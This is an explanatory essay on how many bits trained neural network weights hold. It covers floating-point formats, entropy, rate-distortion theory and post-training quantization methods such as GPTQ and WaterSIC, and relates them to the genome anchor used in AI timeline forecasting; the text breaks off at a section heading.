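# How Many Bits the Weights of a Trained Neural Network Hold, and How Many Parameters a Genome Is Worth

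## Parameters, bits and the question the genome anchor raises

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. The large language models behind current chatbots have billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each constant a little in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a long list of numbers. Its size in bytes on a disk is easy to look up, but the amount of information it holds is harder to determine, because "amount of information" has several meanings, and the values they give can differ by many orders of magnitude.

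Most parameters are in weight matrices. A network layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, each number of which is a weighted sum of the inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs one weight for each input-output pair, so its matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million. A small change to one of them usually changes the output only slightly, which leaves room for compression.

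### How a computer stores one parameter

Computers usually store a parameter as a floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits after a leading 1. For example, the weight 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³. In bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common for language models, its sign bit is 0. Its exponent field holds 124, because the format adds 127 to the power to avoid storing negative numbers. Its seven mantissa bits are 0100000, which stand for 32/128, or 0.25.

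| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1/1024 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1/128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 gives up fine steps between values for a wider range, as *Huff-LLM* (2025), a paper on lossless compression of language models, describes in its survey of weight formats. Some models store integers instead of floating-point numbers. In every format, the stored precision is the number of bits stored per parameter. Multiplying it by the parameter count gives the file size. Eight billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.

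### Bits, bytes and entropy

Shannon (1948) introduced the bit as a unit of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, taking the word from J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. N such devices can store N bits, because together they have 2ᴺ possible states and the base-2 logarithm of 2ᴺ is N. A byte is eight bits, enough to tell 256 possibilities apart. Shannon gave the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, which can send at most five bits per symbol. He added that the actual rate depends on the source that feeds the machine.

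Entropy is the measure that takes the source into account. If a symbol x turns up with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the symbols. Suppose the weights of a toy network take only four values: 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and −1 and 2 an eighth of the time each. A fixed-length code needs two bits per weight. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, and a code that writes the four values as 0, 10, 110 and 111 achieves exactly that average. The common value gets the short codeword. Nothing is lost, and the file shrinks by an eighth.

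Real weights have the same kind of slack, nearly all of it in the exponent. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) applied the formula to the main weight matrices of recent language models and found that the 8-bit exponent field holds only about 2.6 bits of information, while the sign and mantissa use nearly all of their bits. *ZipServ* (2026) measured 2.57 to 2.74 bits in the exponents of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, where the three most frequent exponents cover more than 67% of the weights and the seven most frequent cover over 95%. A BF16 parameter therefore needs about 10.6 bits instead of 16, a compression ratio of roughly 1.51. Working compressors already come close to that. *Huff-LLM* reports that earlier schemes that coded only the exponents saved up to 33% on BF16 models, which leaves about 10.7 bits per parameter.

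This way of measuring has two limits. First, it treats each weight separately, which can overstate the information the weights hold. Shannon had already shown why with English text, where letters depend on the letters before them, so a code that uses pairs and triples can beat one based only on letter frequencies. Any such dependence among the weights would bring the figure below 10.6. Second, and more important for what follows, a lossless compressor has to reproduce every mantissa bit, including bits that have no effect on what the network does, so the fact that those bits look random is not evidence that the network needs them.

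### Loss, perplexity and compute

Finding out what a network needs requires measuring how well it works, and for language models the usual measure is also a count of bits. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛, the losses are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits per token. A compressor using the model's predictions could encode long texts at about that rate.

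Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the source plus a penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. In the toy network above, the entropy is 1.75 bits per weight, but someone who assumes that the four weight values are equally likely will use two bits per weight, a penalty of 0.25 bits. Nobody knows the true entropy of text, so only differences in loss between models are easy to interpret. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

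Perplexity is two raised to the loss in bits, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If compression raises a model's perplexity from 5.0 to 5.2, the loss has gone up by log₂(5.2/5.0), about 0.057 bits per token. Such comparisons are valid only on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

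Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in computing, uses FLOP for the total number of operations and FLOP/s for the rate at which hardware performs them. In a plain feedforward network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs, so a network with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per token. Other designs reuse their parameters more. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put typical ratios between about 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per run. Training repeats these operations over an enormous amount of data. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI.

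### How many bits a genome holds

DNA is also a string of symbols, so the same counting applies. Each position in the double helix holds one base pair, which can take four values (G, C, A or T) and so needs two bits. *Quantifying the Genome*, a textbook section on mouse genetics, calculates the total for mammals in general, since their genomes are all about the same size. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives the exact human figure as 3,054,815,472 base pairs for the 22 numbered chromosomes and the X, which is 6.11 billion bits, or 764 megabytes.

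These counts are for the haploid genome, which has one copy of each chromosome. Most human cells hold two copies, but the second largely repeats the first. *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome* (Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about 20 million bases of variation in a typical diploid genome of more than 6 billion bases.

Two bits per base pair is an upper limit. Unequal base frequencies lower the figure only slightly. Piovesan and colleagues found that G and C together make up 40.9% of the genome, which gives an entropy of 1.98 bits per base pair if G is as common as C and A is as common as T. Repeated sequences lower it much more. Biologists can estimate how much distinct sequence a genome contains by separating its DNA into single strands and timing how long they take to pair up again, since strands from repeated sequences pair sooner. For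 the mouse, *Quantifying the Genome* reports 1.3 to 1.8 billion base pairs of distinct sequence, or 40 to 60% of the total. A calculation from base frequencies alone would therefore overstate the information in the mouse genome by about a factor of two, just as counting weights one at a time can overstate the information in a network.

The genome enters AI forecasting through Cotra's draft report, which estimates when it might become affordable to train a transformative model, one with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Under one of the report's hypotheses, the genome anchor, such a model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. The report uses this parameter count to calculate how much training data the model needs, and then uses the amount of data to calculate the training FLOP. But counting one byte as one parameter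 assumes that each parameter corresponds to eight bits of the genome, a number that comes only from the size of a byte in computer memory. If a trained parameter holds 2 bits, the genome's 6 billion bits are worth 3 billion parameters, and if it holds 16 bits, they are worth 375 million.

### Four quantities measured in bits

The number to divide by depends on which of four quantities "holds" refers to. The size of the file is the parameter count times the stored precision. The shortest description that keeps the behaviour is the fewest bits from which a receiver could build a network that works as well as the original on an agreed test. Capacity is the most that a network of that size could be made to store, regardless of what this one has learned. The size of the recipe is the combined length of the training code, settings, random seed and, by some counts, the training data.

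A network with a billion parameters in BF16 takes up 2 gigabytes. If every weight is zero, the words "one billion zeros" describe the weights completely in 17 bytes of plain text, and a single line of code can produce them. The network still has the same capacity as any other of its design, because training the same architecture on an encyclopedia could fill the same 2 gigabytes with weights that do store something.

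The same network could instead be filled with random numbers from a generator whose 64-bit seed is known. The file is still 2 gigabytes, and this time ordinary compression shrinks it only a little. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the entropy of their exponents works out to about 2.5 bits, almost the same as in the trained models above. By that test, a network that has learned nothing holds about as much per parameter as Llama does. But anyone who has the generator, a program of perhaps a few kilobytes, can rebuild every weight exactly from the 8-byte seed. And if only the network's skill at predicting text needs to be preserved, even the seed is unnecessary, because that skill is no better than chance and a different seed would work just as well.

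A trained network is a less extreme case of the same thing. Its weights are produced by a program, a seed and a large body of data, and if the training run is exactly repeatable, together they are a complete description of the weights. If the receiver already has the training text, the description needs only the program and seed, which may be much smaller than the weight file, but otherwise it must include the text, which may itself be larger than the weights.

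Some of these quantities limit one another. Capacity cannot exceed the size of the file, because a file of N bits can distinguish at most 2ᴺ networks, by the same reasoning Shannon applied to relays. The shortest description that keeps the network's behaviour cannot be longer than the shortest exact description, since an exact copy behaves identically. No such rule links capacity to what a given network has learned, as the network of zeros shows, so measuring one gives only weak evidence about the other.

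The genome has the same ambiguity. Its 750 megabytes are the size of a file that stores every symbol, repeats included, at two bits each. In an animal's development, though, the genome works more like a recipe, and Cotra uses it as an anchor because evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains. Dividing its bits by the bits in a finished network's weights therefore compares a recipe with a product, which may still be useful but needs an argument.

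To estimate how many parameters a genome is worth, we must first choose what the compressed network has to preserve: every stored bit, the perplexity on some text, or the ability to do particular tasks. Quantization (rounding the weights to a few values) and pruning then give upper limits on the number of bits needed to preserve the network's behaviour, memorization tests probe its capacity, and other methods count the bits needed to send the data or the training recipe. These methods measure different things, so agreement between them would mean little until someone has worked out how those things are related. The last step is to divide the genome's 6 billion bits by the number of bits per parameter, and the result can be no more definite than the choice of what to preserve.

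## Choosing what the compressed network must preserve

The number of bits in a set of weights depends on how we measure the difference between the original network and a compressed one, and on how large a difference we tolerate. If the weights were real numbers with endless digits, an exact copy would take infinitely many bits, and the size of a rounded copy would depend on how many digits we kept. Stored weights have a limited number of digits, but that number depends on the file format rather than on what the network has learned. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), a study of how a network's complexity changes during training, points out that noise in the weights therefore dominates the size of a naively compressed file. For this reason, the study measured complexity at a stated level of distortion, and the measured complexity fell as more distortion was allowed.

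### The fewest bits for a given error

Information theory has a standard way to describe this trade-off. A sender has a long sequence of numbers drawn from a known probability distribution, and a receiver must reconstruct them approximately from a message. The rate R is the number of bits sent per number. The distortion D is the average error, for example the average squared difference. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that keeps the average error at or below D, and it equals

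R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where X is the original number, X̂ is its reconstruction, and the minimum covers every way of producing X̂ from X with an average error of at most D. The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits by which knowing X̂ reduces the uncertainty about X. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, carried the definition over to neural networks by letting X be the weights and measuring D on the network's outputs.

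For numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², and squared error as the distortion, the minimum has a simple form. Before the message arrives, the receiver's uncertainty about X is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. Afterwards only the error X − X̂ remains unknown. Its mean square is at most D, and among all distributions with that mean square the bell curve has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πeD) bits. The message has to supply at least the difference:

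R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D ≤ σ², and 0 otherwise.

A code that handles long blocks of numbers together can come arbitrarily close to this limit. If the tolerated error is as large as the variance, the sender can send nothing and the receiver can write zero everywhere.

Solving for the error gives D = σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ, so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. One bit per number leaves a squared error of 25% of the variance, two bits leave 6.25%, three bits 1.6% and four bits 0.4%. The typical size of the error is the square root of D, which halves with each bit. Young (2025) means this typical size when stating in *Radio* that quantization error falls by half per bit.

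Simple rounding does nearly as well. Suppose the sender rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid with step ε, then gives the common grid points short codewords. If the grid is fine, the errors spread evenly between −ε/2 and ε/2, so their mean square is ε²/12. The entropy of the rounded numbers is about ½ log₂(2πeσ²/ε²). Substituting ε² = 12D gives

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D) + ½ log₂(2πe/12),

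and the second term is 0.255 bits, whatever the error. For an error of 1.6% of the variance, the best possible code needs 3 bits per number, while rounding to a grid with a step of 0.43σ needs about 3.25. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, explain the loss geometrically. Rounding many numbers separately confines their joint error to a cube, but a ball of the same volume has a smaller mean square. The calculation holds only at high rates, where the grid is fine compared with the bell curve.

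### Exact weights

The strictest choice is to tolerate no error, so that the receiver recovers every stored bit. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* introduced a compressor, DFloat11, that does this at about 11 bits per parameter. It gives common exponents short codewords and copies the sign and mantissa unchanged. Across 15 models, it used from 10.87 bits per parameter for Llama-3.1-405B to 11.49 for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama model shrinks from 812 to 551 gigabytes, which lets it run on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. These rates exceed the 10.6 bits calculated earlier, probably partly because each codeword must be a whole number of bits long and partly because DFloat11 does not compress parameters outside the linear projection layers.

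The saving comes from the shape of the weight distribution. An exponent records which power-of-two range a weight falls in, and a bell curve puts most of its values in a few of those ranges. With a standard deviation of 1, about 76% of values have an absolute value between 0.25 and 2, a range that three exponents cover. Fewer than 5% have an absolute value above 2, and below 0.25 each range holds about half as many values as the one above it. *LCT* (2026) gives the entropy of such a bell curve in BF16 as 10.464 bits, only 0.081 bits less than a compressor needs if it compresses only the exponent and copies the other bits. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives bounds of 1.6 and 2.67 bits for the exponent entropy of Gaussian-like weights.

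Random weights compress about as well as trained ones, as noted earlier, so the lossless figure measures almost nothing about learning. It depends mostly on the number of mantissa bits. If the same weights had the 23 mantissa bits of FP32, and the extra bits were as random as the present ones, the figure would rise from about 10.5 bits to about 26.5, but users would notice no difference in the network.

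A slightly looser rule would require the same function instead of the same file. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, apart from tiny rounding differences when the computer adds numbers in another order. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orders. A sender can avoid encoding the order by, for example, listing the units by the size of their first weight, which saves log₂(4096!), or about 43,250 bits. That is 0.0026 bits for each of the 16.8 million parameters in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so any practical estimate can leave out this permutation symmetry. Wider layers save even less per parameter, because log₂(n!) grows only a little faster than n while the matrix grows as n².

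### Error in the weights

The next choice is to allow small changes in the weights and measure their size. In *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, Isik, Weissman and No (2021) used the average absolute error as the measure. They proved that in a fully connected network with common activation functions, the change in the output is at most the sum of the layers' relative weight errors multiplied by the product of the layers' norms (a measure of how much each layer can amplify its input). Small enough weight errors therefore guarantee a small output error, but this is a worst-case bound, and the product of norms can be large.

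Isik and colleagues found that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, fitted the normalized weights of standard pretrained networks. For that distribution the rate–distortion function is log₂(1/(λD)) bits per weight, where 1/λ is the average size of a weight and D is the average absolute error allowed. Here too, halving the error takes one more bit per weight. The best reconstruction sets a fraction λ²D² of the weights to exactly zero, which is a quarter of them at one bit per weight and a sixteenth at two bits. A good compressor must therefore prune weights at low rates.

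Researchers disagree about which distribution to assume for the weights. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy treat them as Gaussian because weights are Gaussian at the start of training and remain statistically similar. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes language-model weights as only roughly Gaussian, with heavier tails. The choice matters little here because, at high rates and with squared error, Laplace-distributed weights need only about 0.1 fewer bits each than Gaussian weights of the same variance.

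The choice of what to measure matters more. Equal errors in two weights can have very different effects, since a weight whose input is almost always zero can take nearly any value without affecting the outputs. Gao and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers by pruning and quantizing them in two ways. One minimized the squared error in the weights, and the other multiplied each squared error by an importance score, calculated from how strongly the outputs respond to that weight. At every compression ratio, the importance-weighted version had lower cross-entropy loss on held-out images, and in most cases higher accuracy.

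### Error in a layer's output, and reverse water-filling

Most current quantizers for language models work one layer at a time and measure the change in that layer's output. If W is the weight matrix, Ŵ its compressed version and X the layer's input, the distortion is the average of ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖². To estimate this average, engineers run the original network on sample text, called calibration data, and record how much each input varies and which inputs vary together.

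An error in a weight now counts in proportion to λ, the mean square of the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose two weights have the same variance, one has λ = 16 and the other λ = 1, and we have six bits to divide between them. If each gets three bits, their contributions to the squared output error are 16/64 and 1/64 of the weight variance, which average 0.133. If the sensitive weight gets four bits and the other gets two, the contributions are 16/256 and 1/16. Both equal 0.0625, so the average error is less than half what it was. The average error is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the λ values (here 8.5) when the bits are split equally, but to their geometric mean (here 4) under the best allocation. For the same error, the best allocation therefore saves ½ log₂(8.5/4), or 0.54 bits per weight.

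Taking bits from the less sensitive weight stops paying once it has none left. In this example that happens when the total falls to two bits, all of which go to the sensitive weight. The receiver then replaces the other weight with zero. For n weights of variance σ², the general rule is

D = (1/n) Σ min(σ²λᵢ, τ) and R = (1/n) Σ ½ log₂ max(1, σ²λᵢ/τ).

Information theorists call this reverse water-filling, with τ as the water level. Each weight with σ²λᵢ above τ gets just enough bits to bring its contribution down to τ, and the others get none. When the inputs are correlated, the same rule applies to combinations of weights along the input's principal components, the directions in which it varies independently.

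Young extended the idea from single layers to the whole network. For each group of weights, *Radio* estimates the variance of the weights and the variance of their gradients, which shows how strongly the network's final output responds to those weights. The number of bits for a group is half the base-2 logarithm of the product of these variances, plus a constant that sets the total size. A group with 16 times the product gets two more bits. Young assigned bits by group because sending the receiver a separate choice for each weight would take more bits than it would save.

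Layer-output error depends on the calibration text, so weights that matter only for some other kind of text can receive too few bits. For example, the quantizer in *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) deletes the weights attached to any input whose variance on the calibration text is less than a thousandth of the median, which would harm the network's output on text that does activate those inputs. Layer-output error also measures each layer in isolation, but compressing the earlier layers changes a layer's input, and later layers may amplify its errors or be unaffected by them. Lifar and colleagues found that some of the hardest layers to compress were those whose output the network adds to a running total carried from layer to layer. Minimizing the layer's own error was the wrong goal there, and they had to correct for errors already in the total.

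### How close practical quantizers come to the limit

If the weights are Gaussian and the distortion is layer-output error, reverse water-filling gives a lower limit on the number of bits. To use this method, the decoder would need the principal components, and sending them takes a matrix about as large as the one to compress. *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit* (2026) proves that doing without them adds at most 0.11 bits per weight if the encoder always finds the best match in a list of possible reconstructions. Finding that match is NP-hard even when the possible reconstructions form a plain integer grid, so practical quantizers use approximate methods.

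The usual shortcut, used by GPTQ and related methods, is to round the weights one at a time and adjust the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. GPTQ uses the same grid spacing throughout, and Lifar and colleagues proved that this can leave it arbitrarily far from the limit. WaterSIC uses a finer grid for the weights on inputs that have more variation that a linear formula can't predict from the inputs already considered. With entropy coding, it stays within 0.255 bits of the limit at high rates for any inputs, and the whole gap comes from rounding numbers separately.

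The worst case for GPTQ may be rare. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculated the gap between GPTQ and WaterSIC using real inputs to the layers of Llama-3-8B, but they assumed Gaussian weights. If GPTQ first applies a random rotation to the inputs, it comes within 0.1 bits of WaterSIC, depending on the type of layer.

Lifar and colleagues also tested WaterSIC on real networks. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, without fine-tuning after rounding. The last column converts perplexity into loss.

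| Average bits per weight | Perplexity | Added loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 9.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.92 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 10.57 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 16.19 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 82.44 | 3.08 |

The rates are calculated entropies, but the researchers checked that ordinary compression programs reach the same size. If the added loss were proportional to the squared error, it would grow fourfold with each bit removed. It grows about fivefold from four bits to three, and more than sixfold from three to two. The theory therefore predicts the loss fairly well at the highest rates in the table but poorly at the lowest. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy expect this, and say that effects outside their analysis dominate between 0.5 and 2 bits.

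An entropy-coded version of GPTQ needed 4.01 bits to reach a perplexity of 10.66 on the same network, while WaterSIC reached a lower perplexity with 3 bits. This difference of a whole bit is much more than 0.1 bits, so better allocation of bits is unlikely to explain all of it. The full WaterSIC algorithm also corrects for the errors of earlier layers and rescales the rows and columns after rounding. Such corrections can help a lot even when a quantizer is close to the theoretical limit for each layer, because that limit applies to the error of one layer at a time.

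The limit also applies to a probability distribution, whereas a trained network is a single object. Gao and colleagues concede that in practice someone compresses one set of weights once, and no distribution exists. For the earlier example of weights drawn from a seeded random generator, the formula would give several bits per weight, though the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce them all. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* uses a version of the rate–distortion function for single objects, which replaces the average message length with the length of the shortest program that produces a close enough copy. Researchers can only bound that length from above, by finding good compressors. The WaterSIC result therefore shows that better rounding of Gaussian-looking matrices can improve compression only slightly at high rates. It leaves open whether trained weights have hidden structure,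 or whether a quite different set of weights would do the same job in fewer bits.

### Error in what the network predicts

The remaining measures ignore the weights and look only at what comes out. For language models the most direct one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' probabilities for the next token,

KL = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where p is the original network's probability for a token, q is the compressed network's, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero only if the two agree completely. For small changes it is roughly quadratic in the weight errors, as Gao and colleagues show, so the rule of a fourfold reduction per bit should carry over to it at high rates.

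Similar KL divergences can have different consequences. With only two possible tokens, a shift in probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25 gives a divergence of 0.10 bits and leaves the preferred token the same. A shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.12 bits and changes the preferred token. Uncertain predictions flip first, which fits earlier work, summarized in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), that found four-bit quantization does disproportionate harm on items where the original network already had low confidence. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of changed decisions roughly equals the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and follows a power law in the KL divergence.

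KL divergence also counts every departure from the original as an error, including improvements. Perplexity avoids this problem by comparing each network with the text itself, but a network can change a great deal without its perplexity rising. When Lifar and colleagues fine-tuned the scale factors of their quantized Qwen3-8B, its perplexity was 9.73 at 3.125 bits per weight, the same as the original's, and 9.67 at 4.125 bits, which is better. Qwen3-8B therefore needs no more than about 3.1 bits per weight if it is judged by perplexity on that text, even with a tolerance of zero. However, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) cites work by Jaiswal and colleagues in which pruned and quantized models kept their perplexity but lost abilities on other tasks.

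*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) classifies perplexity and accuracy as capability metrics and KL divergence as a distance metric. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish how good the compressed network is from how similar it is to the original, and they prefer similarity for judging a compression method. Capability is the better choice for the genome anchor, because a transformative model is defined by its impact and need not reproduce another network's predictions. A network that closely copies the original's predictions will also have its abilities, but it could have them without being a copy, so bit counts based on distance can overstate but not understate what the abilities require.

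Benchmark scores measure capability most directly, but they can stay the same even when individual answers change. Suppose the original network answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the compressed one gets 50 of those wrong but answers 50 others correctly. Both score 70%, though 10% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* proposes reporting this percentage, which it calls flips. *Displacement Is Not Direction* separates flips into gains and losses, since only the difference between them changes the score.

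A benchmark also covers only the tasks in it. Eight-bit models usually match the originals on common tests, but *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* collects cases where they did not. On LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, an eight-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B scored 1277 on coding, against 1293 for the original. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 48.8% to 44.3% on a set of mathematics, science and programming tests. The researchers were promoting a lossless alternative and picked examples that supported it, and in the reasoning test they rounded the network's intermediate values as well as its weights. These results justify caution about using eight bits for hard tasks, but they do not show how much of the loss came from rounding the weights.

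Rare facts are the easiest thing to lose without noticing. If a fact affects one token in every billion, and forgetting it adds 20 bits to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by 0.00000002 bits per token, far too little to detect. A network could forget a million such facts before the average rose by 0.02 bits, the amount that WaterSIC added to Llama-3.2-1B at four bits per weight. A benchmark with a few thousand questions would cover only a handful of them. To find the damage, an experimenter has to know which facts the original network held and test each one, which is practical mainly when the experimenter wrote the training data. Even then, the test covers only recall, and a network could pass it after losing the ability to reason with what it recalls.

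## Rounding trained weights to four bits and below

Post-training quantization replaces a trained network's weights with values from a short list. Most methods use calibration text to decide how to round, and a few also tune scale factors at the end, but none retrains the network. Each success sets an upper limit on the bits per parameter, which a better method may lower.

### A grid with a shared scale

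The simplest method is round-to-nearest (RTN). It takes a group of weights, lays an evenly spaced grid from the smallest to the largest, and moves each weight to the closest grid point. With b bits per weight, the grid has 2ᵇ points, so the step between them is (max − min)/(2ᵇ − 1). The file stores the number of each weight's grid point and, once per group, the step (the scale) and the position of zero on the grid (the zero-point).

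Consider eight weights, with two bits for each:

0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0, 1.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2

The eight weights run from −0.3 to 1.8, so the step is 0.7 and the grid points are −0.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8. The outlier, 1.8, keeps its exact value. The other seven round to just two values, −0.3 for 0 and the negative weights and 0.4 for the positive ones. No weight rounds to 1.1. The total squared error is 0.28, the same as if we had set all seven smaller weights to zero. Without the outlier, the grid would be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the error would be 0.03.

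In *R2Q*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the same waste in language models at two bits, where most weights lie near the central grid points and a few outliers occupy the rest. The waste does little harm at four bits, which gives 16 grid points. In *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied RTN to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Perplexity rose from 7.22 at 16 bits to 7.89 at four bits, 11.02 at three bits and 42,446 at two bits.

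Smaller groups help because an outlier makes the rounding coarser only in its own group, but every group needs its own scale. Four-bit values with one 16-bit scale per 64 weights take 4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bits per weight. Kim and colleagues stored a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero-point for each group, and they reduced the group size from 128 weights at four bits to 64 at three and 32 at two. Their "4-bit" setting therefore uses 4.25 bits per weight, their "3-bit" setting 3.5 and their "2-bit" setting 3.0.

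### Rounding one column and correcting the rest

RTN treats each weight alone. Most better methods minimize the layer-output error, ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖², where X now holds all the layer's inputs from the calibration text, one per column. Each row of W produces its own output, so the problem splits into one problem per row. For a row w with rounding errors e = w − ŵ, the squared output error is

e H eᵀ, with H = XXᵀ.

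A diagonal entry Hⱼⱼ measures how large input j tends to be, and an off-diagonal entry Hⱼₖ measures how strongly inputs j and k rise and fall together. Apart from a factor of two, H is the Hessian of the error (its matrix of second derivatives), so researchers call these methods second-order.

GPTQ, a method from 2022, reduces this error greedily:

1. Run the calibration text through the network, and compute H and its inverse for the layer.
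2. Round one column of W to the grid.
3. In each row, shift the weights that are still unrounded so that they cancel as much of the new output error as possible. After rounding weight j, the best shift for weight k is −(wⱼ − ŵⱼ)[H⁻¹]ⱼₖ/[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ.
4. Drop the finished column from H and repeat with the next one, until every column is on the grid.

Suppose a row has two weights, both 0.4, and the grid contains only 0 and 1. The two inputs each have a mean square of 1, and their product averages 0.9. RTN rounds both weights to 0, which gives an output error of 0.4² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.608. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and raises the second by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, to 0.76, which then rounds to 1. The error is now 0.4² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.088, about a seventh of RTN's, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value. The two inputs are nearly equal,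 so the output depends mainly on the sum of the weights, and GPTQ's sum of 1 is closer to the original 0.8 than RTN's sum of 0.

GPTQ never returns to a column it has rounded. In *ReQuant*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a finished rounding and go through the weights again, moving each by up to two grid steps if that lowers the output error. In the example, their procedure would start from RTN's two zeros, raise one of them to 1 and reach GPTQ's answer. They report that after several passes, a network first rounded with RTN can perform nearly as well as one rounded with GPTAQ, or better. GPTAQ is a refinement of GPTQ that measures the error on the inputs a layer will actually receive from the rounded layers before it.

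All these corrections depend on a good estimate of H. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, H has 4,096 diagonal entries and about 8.4 million distinct off-diagonal ones. Kim and colleagues compared estimates from 8 to 2,048 text samples with one from 4,096 samples. The diagonal entries stabilized with few samples, but the off-diagonal ones remained unstable even with the larger sets. When they gave GPTQ four samples or fewer, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose above 100.

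The paper's own method, DASH-Q, ignores the off-diagonal entries. It rounds the weights, finds the scale and zero-point that best fit the rounded values (counting each weight's error in proportion to Hⱼⱼ), then rounds again, nine times in all. In the two-weight example, this would discard the correlation that GPTQ uses. But DASH-Q's result hardly depends on the sample, and perplexity stayed between 8.22 and 8.36 at every set size, even with two samples.

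### Outliers and rotations

Some methods handle outliers by storing them separately. OWQ keeps the most sensitive columns at higher precision, which raised its two-bit setting to between 2.26 and 2.92 bits per weight, not counting the scales, in tests by Kim and colleagues. AWQ instead scales up the weights on the most active inputs before rounding, so that they lose less precision. At two bits this does more harm than good, because the larger weights widen the spacing of the rounding grid for all the others.

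A rotation spreads outliers out without storing anything extra for them. If R is a rotation matrix, then WX = (WR)(RᵀX), so an engineer can round WR instead of W and rotate the inputs to match. A common choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all plus or minus the same number. Applied to the eight weights above, it makes each new number a sum or difference of all eight, divided by √8:

0.64, 1.06, 0.42, 0.57, −0.64, −0.64, −0.71, −0.42

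After the rotation, the outlier adds or subtracts 0.64 in every position. A two-bit grid from −0.71 to 1.06 leaves a squared error of 0.13, less than half the original 0.28, and rotating back does not change that error. The rotation matrix takes up almost no space in the file because a computer can rebuild it from a short rule or a seed. Some rotations do add work each time the network runs.

On real networks, rotation gives mixed results. Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *D2Quant*, ran GPTQ at two bits with and without a Hadamard rotation. On Qwen3-8B the rotation lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 23.28 to 15.27 and raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 47.8% to 54.1%. On Llama-3-70B it raised perplexity from 9.31 to 19.76 and lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 39.5%. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy's more favourable calculation for rotated GPTQ applies to high rates, so it offers little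 evidence about two bits. Kim and colleagues suggest that one reason for the failures is that rotation evens out the importance of the weights as well as their size, so the quantizer can no longer favour the few that matter most.

### Rounding several weights together

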